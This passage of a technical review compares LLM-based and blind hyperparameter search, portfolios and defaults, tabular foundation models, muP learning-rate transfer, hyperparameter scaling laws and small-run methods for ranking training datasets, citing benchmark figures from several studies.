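That conclusion needs some qualification. Random search lost little time to crashes because each took less than 30 seconds, and it completed about 250 trials, only a tenth fewer than TPE. The LLM that named configurations almost never crashed, yet it finished last because it explored so little. It made small adjustments within a safe region around the starting point, and the average distance between consecutive proposals was about a seventh of TPE's. Using a version of the model with 0.8 billion parameters made almost no difference (0.9908), so any extra knowledge of machine learning in the larger model was of little use when all it could do was pick.

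### Adding an LLM to the blind search

The best result in the study came from Centaur, a method designed by Ferreira and colleagues that combines CMA-ES with an LLM. CMA-ES proposes a configuration on every trial. On a random 30% of trials, the LLM receives the proposal along with CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and may substitute its own choice, which it nearly always did. CMA-ES then updates on the result, whichever of the two chose the configuration. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, Centaur reached 0.9739.

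One override shows what the LLM contributed. CMA-ES had proposed a batch size of 61, a total batch size of 133,143 and long-range attention in every layer. The LLM changed these to 64, 131,072 and short-range attention throughout, and raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. This configuration got the best score in that run so far. The new batch sizes are powers of two, which suit the hardware. A whitelist that allowed only powers of two could provide that part of the benefit without a knowledgeable selector. The attention pattern is harder to write into a whitelist, because the LLM picked one that saves memory at that particular depth.

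It is less clear how much of Centaur's gain comes from expertise. It scored 0.9766 with a 0.8-billion-parameter LLM, 0.9763 with a 27-billion-parameter one and 0.9767 with Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Opus did clearly better, and the smallest model nearly matched it when given 10% of the trials instead of 30% (0.9744, from two runs). When the 27-billion-parameter model had 80% of the trials, the result worsened to 0.9902. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues break down, the LLM's trials produced new best scores slightly less often than CMA-ES's own (6 out of 88, against 18 out of 187). None of the nine methods replaces the LLM's choices with, say, random draws close to the best configuration, which would show whether CMA-ES gained from the LLM's knowledge or just from occasional changes to its search. CMA-ES alone also varied widely, from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829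 in its worst, and part of Centaur's gain came from preventing the bad runs.

TPE finished 0.0029, or about 0.3%, behind Centaur with Opus. Taken at face value, this gap measures how much the selector's ignorance of machine learning hurt the result on this task. But the gap is one and a half times the standard deviation of TPE's runs, and each method had three runs, so the difference is suggestive at best.

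Ferreira and colleagues also let LLMs rewrite the training code freely, as in Karpathy's original project. Model size mattered a great deal here. The smallest model scored 0.9910, the 27-billion-parameter model 0.9814, and Opus 0.9770, practically the same as TPE. A whitelist rules out rewriting the code, and on this task a designer would have lost nothing by ruling it out. But the trend should worry anyone who relies on the selector's ignorance as a second safeguard, because expertise that made no difference inside the fixed space improved results once the model could write code.

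### How far the result carries

The study covers a single task with three runs per method. The blind methods also had human help. They started from an expert's working configuration and searched hand-set ranges, which put seven of the hyperparameters, including all four learning rates, on a logarithmic scale. Each learning rate could vary by a factor of between 40 and 200, which is wide but still excludes most of the values that would ruin training. The study therefore shows what a blind selector can do with a well-made list, as the whitelist proposal assumes, but it provides little evidence about a carelessly made one.

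The scores are also the best of several hundred results on the same held-out text, so luck has inflated them somewhat, probably more for the methods that searched more widely. The Qwen models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and none of the LLMs could look anything up or use tools. A stronger or less restricted model might have searched better.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly with newer models. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) returns to the same five-minute task, but it mainly compares an LLM working alone with one guided by a statistical model, so neither side is blind. The nearest substitute is *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In its system, Sara, an LLM supervises a blind optimizer and can accept its proposals, overrule them, or change the ranges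 partway through. The paper compares Sara with Ax, a blind tool from Meta, on three neural network tuning tasks from the public benchmark LCBench, with ten runs each. The figures are the median gaps to the best possible result.

| Task | Evenly spread points | Ax (blind) | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
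| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |

The LLMs given a description of the task did well early on because they started in the region an experienced practitioner would try, while Ax used its first trials to find it. By the end, the differences between Ax and Sara were small, though mostly in Sara's favour. Centaur, the winner of the earlier study, did worse than evenly spread points on two of the three tasks, so its lead on the autoresearch task doesn't seem to generalise. Brunzema and colleagues suspect that Centaur's warm-up trials and fixed schedule for consulting the LLM stop it from adapting early.

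Results from newer models are also harder to interpret because the models may remember the benchmark. Brunzema and colleagues renamed the parameters of artificial test functions and moved their optima, but an LLM working without the optimizer still sometimes recognised the function and used what it remembered. LCBench has been public for years, so some of the head start there could come from remembering the benchmark rather than understanding training.

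### Eight tabular datasets and one default

An LLM's good start might come from the fixed default configuration that systems of this kind usually try before they consult the LLM. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) noticed this practice and, in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested how much of the apparent advantage was due to the default.

The experiments used eight tabular classification datasets, with tasks such as detecting spam email, and five random seeds for each. The search space covered four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines. The LLM, Claude Haiku, received a description of the data, the best configuration so far and the record of attempts, and proposed one configuration at a time. The experimenters chose its starting configuration, a random forest of 100 trees. The table shows the best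 average cross-validation accuracy after a given number of trials.

| Method | 1 trial | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default alone | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Default, then Haiku | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |

The LLM's system appears to lead random search by five points after one trial, before the LLM has proposed anything. The LLM's proposals added 0.40 points over the rest of the 12 trials. On test data not used in the search, they brought no gain over the default (−0.01 points, 95% interval −0.22 to 0.19).

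Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default as its first trial. The LLM led by 0.20 points after two trials, but the lead was gone after five. After twelve, random search was ahead by 0.37 points, although the interval (0.02 to 0.82) only just excludes zero. In this experiment, one good entry on the list helped more than an LLM selector, but somebody still has to supply that entry, by hand or from records of past tasks.

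The small gains also weaken the case for blind search. On seven of the eight datasets, 40 trials of TPE did not beat the LLM's system on test data by a statistically detectable amount, and most methods, including the default alone, finished within about a point of each other. On such tasks, neither knowledge nor search improves results much, and a list with one sensible option would have been enough.

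### The vehicle dataset

The exception is the vehicle dataset, where the task is to sort vehicles into four classes. The default scored 73.5% on test data. Random search reached 82.4%, TPE 81.4%, and two other blind methods came close to 80%. The system with Haiku finished at 73.3%. It had only 12 trials against 40 for random search, but extending its run to 40 did not improve its best cross-validation score. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the LLM kept proposing "reasonable" configurations that stayed close to its prior assumptions about what works. Random search makes no such assumptions and tried odd-looking configurations, some of which were much better.

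Knowledge seems to have held the selector back here, as it might for a materials designer whose dataset breaks the usual rules of thumb, but poor search could produce the same result. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had LLMs minimise functions using prompts that gave only the permitted ranges, so that no knowledge of the task could mislead them. The models still searched greedily, and when shown ten random points and their scores, they put the next point close to the best of the ten. Over 50 trials this worked well on functions with many acceptable low points, where the LLMs beat CMA-ES on 82 problems out of 100 on average. On physics problems with isolated optima they won 40 out of 100, and explored about 22% of the space compared with 71% for CMA-ES. Haiku on vehicle, and Qwen in the autoresearch study, may have searched greedily too. Hiding the hyperparameter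 names on the vehicle task would help to separate the two explanations.

Random search overtakes Haiku by the twelfth trial, but it probably doesn't overtake the best LLMs tested. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven LLMs, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, reached 82.0% on the vehicle dataset after 12 proposals. GPT-5-chat, also a leading model, reached only 75.1%. Averaged over all eight datasets, the two best models reached 89.9% in cross-validation after the default and 12 proposals. Random search with the default reached roughly 89.5% after 12 trials, and without the default it needed about 40 trials to reach 90.0%. The two best models therefore saved about two dozen trials, which take very little compute. Their advantage comes almost entirely from vehicle, and without that dataset all seven models tie.

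### Where other studies agree and disagree

The study by Rychert and colleagues gives the most support to the view that knowledge helps. They repeated the original LLAMBO experiments with a different LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, on 25 tasks that combined five small datasets with five kinds of model. Starting configurations from the LLM gave better early results than random or evenly spread ones, and its later candidates were better than TPE's. When they removed the problem description and hyperparameter names, its score predictions became markedly worse, so the LLM was using what the names mean. Its predictions were still less accurate than those of ordinary statistical models fitted to the same trials.

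This evidence for an expert selector is limited because the runs lasted only 25 trials after the starting points, and the datasets include Iris and Wine, which appear in many tutorials that an LLM will have been trained on. The LLM was also compared with random and evenly spread starting points but not with a good default, an omission that Rodrigues and colleagues set out to correct. The LLM's starting points beat the random ones even when the prompts gave no context, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from generally sensible settings.

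The number of hyperparameters may also matter. *Beyond the Prompt* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recounts earlier results from tuning software, where the options are things like a database's memory limits. Starting points from an LLM led to top performance on all problems with fewer than six options and on half of those with six to eleven. Beyond eleven, the advantage collapsed and blind statistical methods did better. The autoresearch task has 14 hyperparameters, so the LLM's failure there fits the pattern. But the limit is apparently not a hard one. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reports later experiments with a budget of 24 measured configurations. An LLM's rules about the domain gave no advantage over a simple blind learner when the LLM just wrote them down and used them. When the LLM also checked each of its starting proposals against the rules, the method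 ranked best or joint best on 44 of 49 datasets, including 16 of the 17 with the most options.

The order in which the two kinds of selector are used also seems to matter. In *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026), Srinivasan and Menzies compared seven methods on 105 tasks, again mostly from software engineering, with around 20 measured configurations per run. In their best method, a blind learner called EZR chose the first ten and an LLM chose the rest. This method was best, or statistically tied with the best, on 85% of tasks, compared with 75% for the LLM alone, 71% for EZR alone and 49% for random sampling. Methods that started with the LLM and then switched to a blind learner scored 74% and 70%. This agrees with Redko and colleagues' observation that a selector that stays close to the best known point is more useful once something else has found a good region.

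The LLM's half of that method probably didn't draw much on expertise. It was prompted not to use values from its prior knowledge of the domain and to keep to the listed ranges, and it mainly had a record of scores to work from. The gain in quality was also small. On a scale where 0% is the typical untuned configuration and 100% the best one on record, the combined method averaged 75.8% and EZR alone 73.0%. EZR took 0.04 seconds per run to choose its configurations, and the combined method took nearly two minutes.

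## Experiments with few trials: expertise, stored records and formulas

A blind method with three hundred trials can succeed even if most of them find nothing useful. When each trial takes a lot of time or computing power, a selector may get only ten, or one. The selector's expertise could then supply the information that search would have provided, but so could a record of what worked on past tasks, or a formula that somebody fitted to earlier training runs.

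### Ten trials per task

Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, compared an LLM's expertise with a stored record on 22 tasks from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. The LLM, DeepSeek-R1, received a short summary of each dataset instead of the data itself. The summary listed the quantity to predict, the scoring rule, the number of rows, the column types and any missing values.

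The LLM's job was much like choosing from an approved list. It had to name ten configurations, drawn from four kinds of model: a simple neural network and three versions of gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The prompt listed the permitted values of every hyperparameter, and the software moved any unlisted number to the nearest permitted value. The software then trained the ten models and blended their predictions. The score is the percentage of entries on the competition's leaderboard that the blend beat, averaged over the 22 tasks with eight random seeds each.

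| Source of the configurations | Models trained per task | Leaderboard entries beaten |
|---|---|---|
| LLM shown past tasks and what worked on them | 10 | 72.7% |
| LLM using only its own knowledge | 10 | 70.4% |
| Random draws from what worked on past tasks | 10 | 70.0% |
| Best blind search | 10 | 65.7% |
| Extensive search | Many more | 77.7% |

The random draws ignored the summary of the new task, yet they came within 0.4 points of the LLM's own knowledge. The LLM was ahead on 14 of the 22 tasks (on two of them by just 0.02 points) and the random draws on eight. The 90% intervals around the two averages overlap and reflect only the variation between seeds, so a different set of tasks could easily reverse the order. The LLM may also have had some help, because the sample summary in the paper includes the competition's name and DeepSeek-R1 could have read public solutions to these competitions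 during training.

Attia El Hili and colleagues built the record by running the blind optimizer HEBO at length on other tasks and keeping the configurations that contributed most to the best blends. People chose the four kinds of model and the permitted values, but no expert picked the configurations. A designer could therefore run the search once, in advance, and let a selector without machine learning expertise use the results whenever trials are scarce.

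Blind search did poorly partly because ten trials were too few for it to learn from the scores. HEBO starts with random draws, one more than the number of hyperparameters, before it uses any scores. The best search method also split its ten trials among four kinds of model, so it can hardly have got past the random stage. Its 65.7% is close to what random draws from the whole search space would achieve, and random draws from the record beat it by 4.3 points.

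Showing the LLM the past tasks raised its score to 72.7%, 2.7 points above drawing at random from the same record. That difference is the study's best estimate of what a selector gains by matching a new task to similar old ones, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On a task from the carmaker Mercedes, with 4,209 rows and 376 columns, the LLM scored 36.4% using its own knowledge and 17.8% after seeing the past tasks. On predicting the strength of concrete, which is fairly close to the electrolyte case, the best blind search reached 88.8%, the LLM about 74% with or without past tasks, and the random draws 59.4%, although the scores varied a lot between seeds. Attia El Hili and colleagues report that the LLM's advantage from past tasks shrinks on small datasets and on those with many columns relative to rows. Measurements of new materials often produce such datasets.

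### A test with a known answer

Competition results can't show how the LLM uses past tasks, so the same paper includes a smaller experiment with a single hyperparameter. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data while penalising large weights:

$$\hat{w}(\lambda) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

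The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too low, the model fits the noise in its training examples, and if it is too high, the model ignores real patterns. The best value depends on how many examples there are, how far apart the classes are and how strongly the inputs are correlated. The LLM had to choose from eight values, the powers of ten from 0.0001 to 1,000.

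The tasks used artificial data from known distributions, so a formula gave the true error for every $\lambda$ without any training. This let Attia El Hili and colleagues measure regret, the error at the chosen $\lambda$ minus the error at the best one. They showed the LLM between one and 100 solved tasks before each new one and compared its choices with those of two simple baselines. The first took the geometric mean of the best $\lambda$ values from the solved tasks and ignored the new task. The second was a logistic regression trained on the solved tasks to predict the best $\lambda$ from a task's description.

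Of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, only the largest consistently beat both baselines as the number of solved examples grew, and its lead widened with more examples. The smaller models stayed close to the baselines. The largest model's stored knowledge did not change, so it must have learned at least that improvement from the examples. But the prompt named ridge regression, so the model may also have recalled some of the theory. Describing the same tasks without naming the method would help separate learning from recall. Either way, the skill is matching knowledge, and logistic regression is a weak competitor, so a better statistical model trained on more solved tasks might do as well.

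### Defaults and portfolios

AutoML tools used records of past tasks long before LLMs could read them. Auto-sklearn, a 2015 successor to Auto-WEKA, describes a new dataset by simple statistics, finds the past datasets with the most similar statistics, and first tries the configurations that worked best on those. After this "warm start", it runs an ordinary blind search.

With very few trials there may be no search to warm up, and the starting list has to be good enough by itself. A short list of configurations that cover for one another's weaknesses is called a portfolio. If $\ell_t(\lambda)$ is the loss of configuration $\lambda$ on past task $t$, and there are $T$ past tasks, the aim is to find a small set $S$ that makes

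$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \min_{\lambda \in S}\ \ell_t(\lambda)$$

as low as possible. Testing every possible set would take too long, so a program can start with the configuration that has the lowest average loss and keep adding whichever one lowers the total most. An invented example shows why the result differs from a list of the best performers.

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average loss |
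|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The program picks A first. B is second best on average, but adding it lowers the loss only from 0.20 to 0.193. Adding C lowers it to 0.16, because C is excellent on the third task, where A is mediocre. The program can choose C without any information about why it suits that task.

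Such a list can look strange to a specialist. *Practical and sample efficient zero-shot HPO* (2020) includes one with five configurations for gradient boosting. Four of them build between 714 and 992 trees with learning rates from 0.07 to 0.22. The fifth builds only 92 and has the lowest learning rate, 0.025. Many practitioners would reject that combination because the model may barely have begun to fit the data. Presumably this configuration did better than the other four on some of the past tasks.

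A selector with time for several trials can try a portfolio's entries in order. *TabRepo* (2023) does this until time runs out, then combines the best of the models trained so far. When only one trial is possible, the selector has to pick an entry without testing any. *Mining Robust Default Configurations for Resource-constrained AutoML* (2022) finds the most similar past task and uses the portfolio's entry for it. On 62 datasets, this method beat several alternatives, including auto-sklearn's meta-learning. The default that scored 88.7% in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues is in effect a portfolio with one entry.

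But choosing the wrong default model can lead to much higher error. TabRepo also compares models at their default settings, using an error score where lower is better. CatBoost and XGBoost, both gradient boosting packages, scored 0.586 and 0.734, while extremely randomised trees scored 0.883. The list's author could use such a table to make the right choice.

### Models that need no configuration

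TabPFN, a more recent approach from the company Prior Labs, removes most of the choice. It is a neural network that comes already trained. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that it was trained entirely on artificial tables generated from random systems of cause and effect. It learned to use a table of solved examples to fill in the missing answers for new rows. A user gives it the electrolyte measurements and the new compounds, and it returns predictions without changing any of its parameters. Networks of this kind are called tabular foundation models. The paper applies TabPFN to energetic materials such as explosives, and reports that it takes only a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

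*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. For most kinds of model, it ran one default and 200 random configurations, and it also combined the tuned models into ensembles. The version of TabPFN available at the time accepted at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. It led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets within those limits. That result included tuning, but Erickson and colleagues also found that foundation models did well on small datasets without tuning.

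The field has changed quickly since. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in TabArena's current top ten is either a foundation model at its default settings or a highly optimised AutoML system. TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. On TabArena, it scores 130 Elo points above AutoGluon, a leading AutoML tool, in a fifth of the time. A 130-point lead means winning about two comparisons out of three. These are the developer's own figures.

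Results are more mixed on benchmarks with harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026), several of whose authors also work at Prior Labs, compares untuned foundation models with conventional models on 142 datasets, giving the conventional models 25 random configurations each and an ensemble. At least one foundation model clearly beat all the conventional ones on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another fifth. The foundation models did worst on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped tasks, which require predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 narrows these gaps, but tuned neural networks still lead overall on grouped and large datasets.

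An electrolyte predictor meant for new families of compounds faces a grouped task, where it would be unwise to assume that the untuned model is best. It is not always best in smaller comparisons either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes and heart disease data, but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). A selector with only three trials could run a foundation model, a boosted-tree default and a neural network default, and keep whichever scored best.

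### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Using a ready-made network isn't an option when the task is to train a new large one. A company that trains a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters may be able to afford only one full run. The usual approach is to run many trials on a small model and transfer the best settings to the large one.

The learning rate has to change with the width of the network. Adam, a common rule for updating a network, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. If a neuron has $d$ inputs, each of size about 1, the changes to its weights tend to push its output in the same direction, so the output moves by about $\eta d$. A learning rate that worked well with layers of 256 neurons will therefore move the outputs sixteen times as far with layers of 4,096, and training may fail.

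Maximal update parametrization, or muP, corrects for this by adjusting the learning rates and the random starting weights as the network gets wider. For the hidden layers, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) sets out, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the width:

$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{d_{\text{small}}}{d_{\text{large}}}$$

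If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.004, the rule gives 0.00025 at width 4,096. *σTransfer* (2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as one full training run, and they trained the large model only once.

Other scientists already use the method as a ready-made recipe. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for slow calculations in particle physics, describes tuning the learning rate on a small network and applying it to larger ones. The paper does not transfer the settings for regularization (penalties like the one in ridge regression), because the method generally doesn't work for those. A physicist has to know about that exception unless the tool locks those settings.

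There are other exceptions to hyperparameter transfer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. New network designs can also need their own rules. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives one for networks that grow by adding Fourier modes, the wave patterns they combine to build a solution. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), Ghosh, Wu and Bietti construct artificial problems where transfer is no better than tuning the large model directly, even with muP.

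Applying such rules takes only a multiplication, without the constructive knowledge needed to derive them. Even the people who derived muP may not have fully understood why it works so well in practice. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that a single change to the standard setup makes its settings transfer about as well as muP's.

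### A formula from 3,700 training runs

A different approach is to train many models of different sizes, find the best settings for each and fit a curve. Such a curve is called a hyperparameter scaling law. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models to get theirs, using nearly a million hours of processor time at a cost of over \$1 million. Their Step Law gives the best learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ (how much text the model processes between updates):

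$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary, and $D$ is the amount of training text. Both $D$ and $B$ are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text,

$$\eta = 1.79 \times (10^9)^{-0.713} \times (10^{11})^{0.307} \approx 0.0016$$

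$$B = 0.58 \times (10^{11})^{0.571} \approx 1.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

Li and colleagues kept this case out of the fit to test the formula on it. They trained 120 models of this size with different pairs of values. The formula's settings, which can be worked out on a pocket calculator, gave a loss only 0.09% above that of the best model.

A less accurate formula also raised the loss only slightly. An earlier law from the company DeepSeek gives about half the learning rate for the same case, and according to Li and colleagues it led to a loss 0.93% above the best. The loss changes little near the optimum, so a selector doesn't have to find it exactly. In a very large run, however, even a 1% difference in loss may be worth a lot of money.

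### Using a formula outside its range

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.00037 and a batch size of 19 million tokens. But Li and colleagues fitted it on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. The larger run has 70 times as many parameters and 150 times as much text as the largest in their data, and a user couldn't tell from the formula that it was being applied so far outside that range. Those who think the selector needs expertise can therefore argue that somebody has to notice when a formula no longer applies, and that this requires understanding why it worked.

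The tool can store the range next to the formula and refuse any request outside it. This check only compares two numbers with their limits, so it requires no understanding of training. Erickson and colleagues similarly ran each model only on datasets within its stated limits.

This works for limits that somebody has written down correctly. Even simple limits can be uncertain. Prior Labs gives 100,000 rows as the limit for TabPFN-2.5, while *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives 50,000 and describes such limits as soft. A bigger problem is that a formula can depend on conditions that don't appear in it. The Step Law gives a higher learning rate for more training text, but *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the best learning rate falls as the text grows when the batch size stays fixed at 128. The two results are compatible because the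 Step Law assumes that the batch grows too, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If a selector orders a model of 500 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, on a machine that can only handle small batches, the request would pass a check on those two numbers because both are within the range, but the formula would set the learning rate too high.

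The list of such conditions may be long. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, notes that its scaling law depends strongly on the dataset used to measure the loss and on the type of curve. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the report's law gives a learning rate of 0.00051. A law from another model, Laguna, which uses the same update rule, gives 0.00016, or about 0.00032 after a rough correction for the way the learning rate falls during training. Each condition is easy to check, but thinking to check it takes diagnostic knowledge. The tool's author can supply that knowledge, at least for the kinds of training they anticipated.

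The tool can also test a formula before relying on it. It could train models of three small sizes at several learning rates each, and check whether the best rate changes with size as the formula predicts. If it doesn't, the tool can block the large run or fit a new curve. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* offers measures of how well settings transfer, which a program could compute automatically. The test would catch a condition that the author had forgotten, provided it also affects small models. It could miss problems that appear only late in a long run, like the weakening of muP's transfer, because it uses small, short runs to limit compute.

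Some limits depend on what the model is for, which the tool can't determine from the data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same records of card payments. One wants to find past fraud that nobody noticed, so holding out random payments is a fair test. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to test on payments made later than those in the training data, since a random split would make the model look better than it is. Similarly, a dataset of electrolytes doesn't show whether the system will need predictions for familiar oxides or for a family of compounds that nobody has measured. The selector has this information from its own work. If the form included a question about whether the new compounds belong to families in the dataset, the tool could choose the right test instead of relying on a default that does badly on new groups.

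## Experiments on choosing datasets and search spaces

When the electrolyte system picks a poor configuration, the validation score is usually poor too, and the system can try another. Poor choices in the form's other two fields, the dataset and the search space, are harder to detect. A flawed dataset can raise the score, and if a search space excludes every good configuration, no trial within it will show what is missing.

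### Ranking datasets with small runs

Companies that train large language models have to choose between collections of text that are too big to test at full scale. They usually train a small model on each collection, rank the collections by how well the small models do, and train the large model on the top-ranked one. This takes no understanding of the text, but it works only if the ranking stays roughly the same as models grow.

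Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often it does. They prepared 25 collections, or data recipes, which differed in their sources, in how strictly they filtered out poor pages and in how they removed duplicates. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about a billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. That made 1,050 models, which they scored on ten multiple-choice tests. For each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, they then checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the largest ones. The share of pairs on which they agree is the decision accuracy:

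$$\frac{\text{number of pairs with } (s_A-s_B)(t_A-t_B)>0}{300}$$

Here $s_A$ is the small model's score on recipe $A$, and $t_A$ is the large model's score averaged over its three seeds. The product is positive when the same recipe scores higher at both sizes. Guessing the winner would be right 50% of the time.

Ranking the recipes with models of 150 million parameters gave the right order for about 80% of the pairs. Training each model takes roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 recipes this way takes about half the compute of one full run. The method still gets about 60 pairs wrong. In most of these, the two recipes presumably perform about equally well, so the wrong choice does little harm, but decision accuracy counts every mistake equally.

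The results also depend heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute predicted the winners consistently. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the runs used nearly as much compute as the target. A test is predictable only if the recipes' scores differ by more than the random variation between runs, and even among the largest models, two runs on the same recipe could differ by a couple of points. Magnusson and colleagues found that a finer measure sometimes helps. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by their share of correct answers, raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but it did not help on two mathematics tests.

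Ranking recipes at one small size can't predict a crossover, where a recipe that starts out behind overtakes another because it improves faster with scale. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results at several sizes and extrapolating it. None led to better decisions than the plain ranking for the same compute. This is encouraging for a blind selector, because the simplest procedure did as well as the more sophisticated ones. However, the study only covers models up to a billion parameters and a single ratio of text to model size.

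A conductivity predictor is usually small enough to train in full on every dataset in the list. The common test is the part of the design that still applies. Every recipe was scored on the same ten tests, so none could rank higher because its tests were easier. A tool could do the same for electrolytes by scoring every model on one set of compounds that belongs to none of the datasets.

### The dataset and the learning rate

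*DataDecide* trained every recipe with the same hyperparameters at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that this can favour whichever dataset happens to suit those settings. In practice, a company tunes the hyperparameters after it has chosen the data, so it wants the dataset that will be best after tuning:

$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{i}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \ell_{\text{val}}\left(\theta(D_i;\lambda)\right)$$

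Here $\theta(D_i;\lambda)$ is the model trained on dataset $D_i$ with hyperparameters $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its validation loss.

Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a well-known web dataset, and separately on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. Training on DCLM gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results when the rate was slightly higher.

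They explain the reversal by looking at one step of training. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -g\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\eta^2$$

where $g$ measures how well the direction of the step agrees with what would lower the validation loss, and $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose dataset A has $g=1$ and $h=8$, and dataset B has $g=0.9$ and $h=4$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07. Neither dataset has changed, but the second term now outweighs A's advantage in the first.

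Training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual fixes this by making the second term negligible. The small models then learn very little, but only their order matters. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes, comparing the small models' order with that of larger models tuned separately for each recipe. For three families of small model, agreement was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

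A selector that fixed a sensible configuration and then compared datasets would run into this problem, and nothing in its scores would look wrong. Noticing the problem took diagnostic knowledge, but applying the remedy takes only one line in the tool. Wang and colleagues tested the remedy only on training runs that use each text once.

### Predicting the best mixture

A dataset can also be a blend, such as 60% web pages, 25% code and 15% encyclopedia articles. With 17 sources there are far too many blends to try, even with small models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, turn the choice into an ordinary prediction problem with four steps:

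1. Draw 512 random blends, some dominated by a few sources and some nearly even. Train a tiny model on a billion tokens of each and record its validation loss.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts the loss from the 17 proportions. The 512 runs are its training examples.
3. Use the regression model to predict the loss of a million new blends, which takes less than ten seconds, and average the best 100.
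4. Train the large model on that average.

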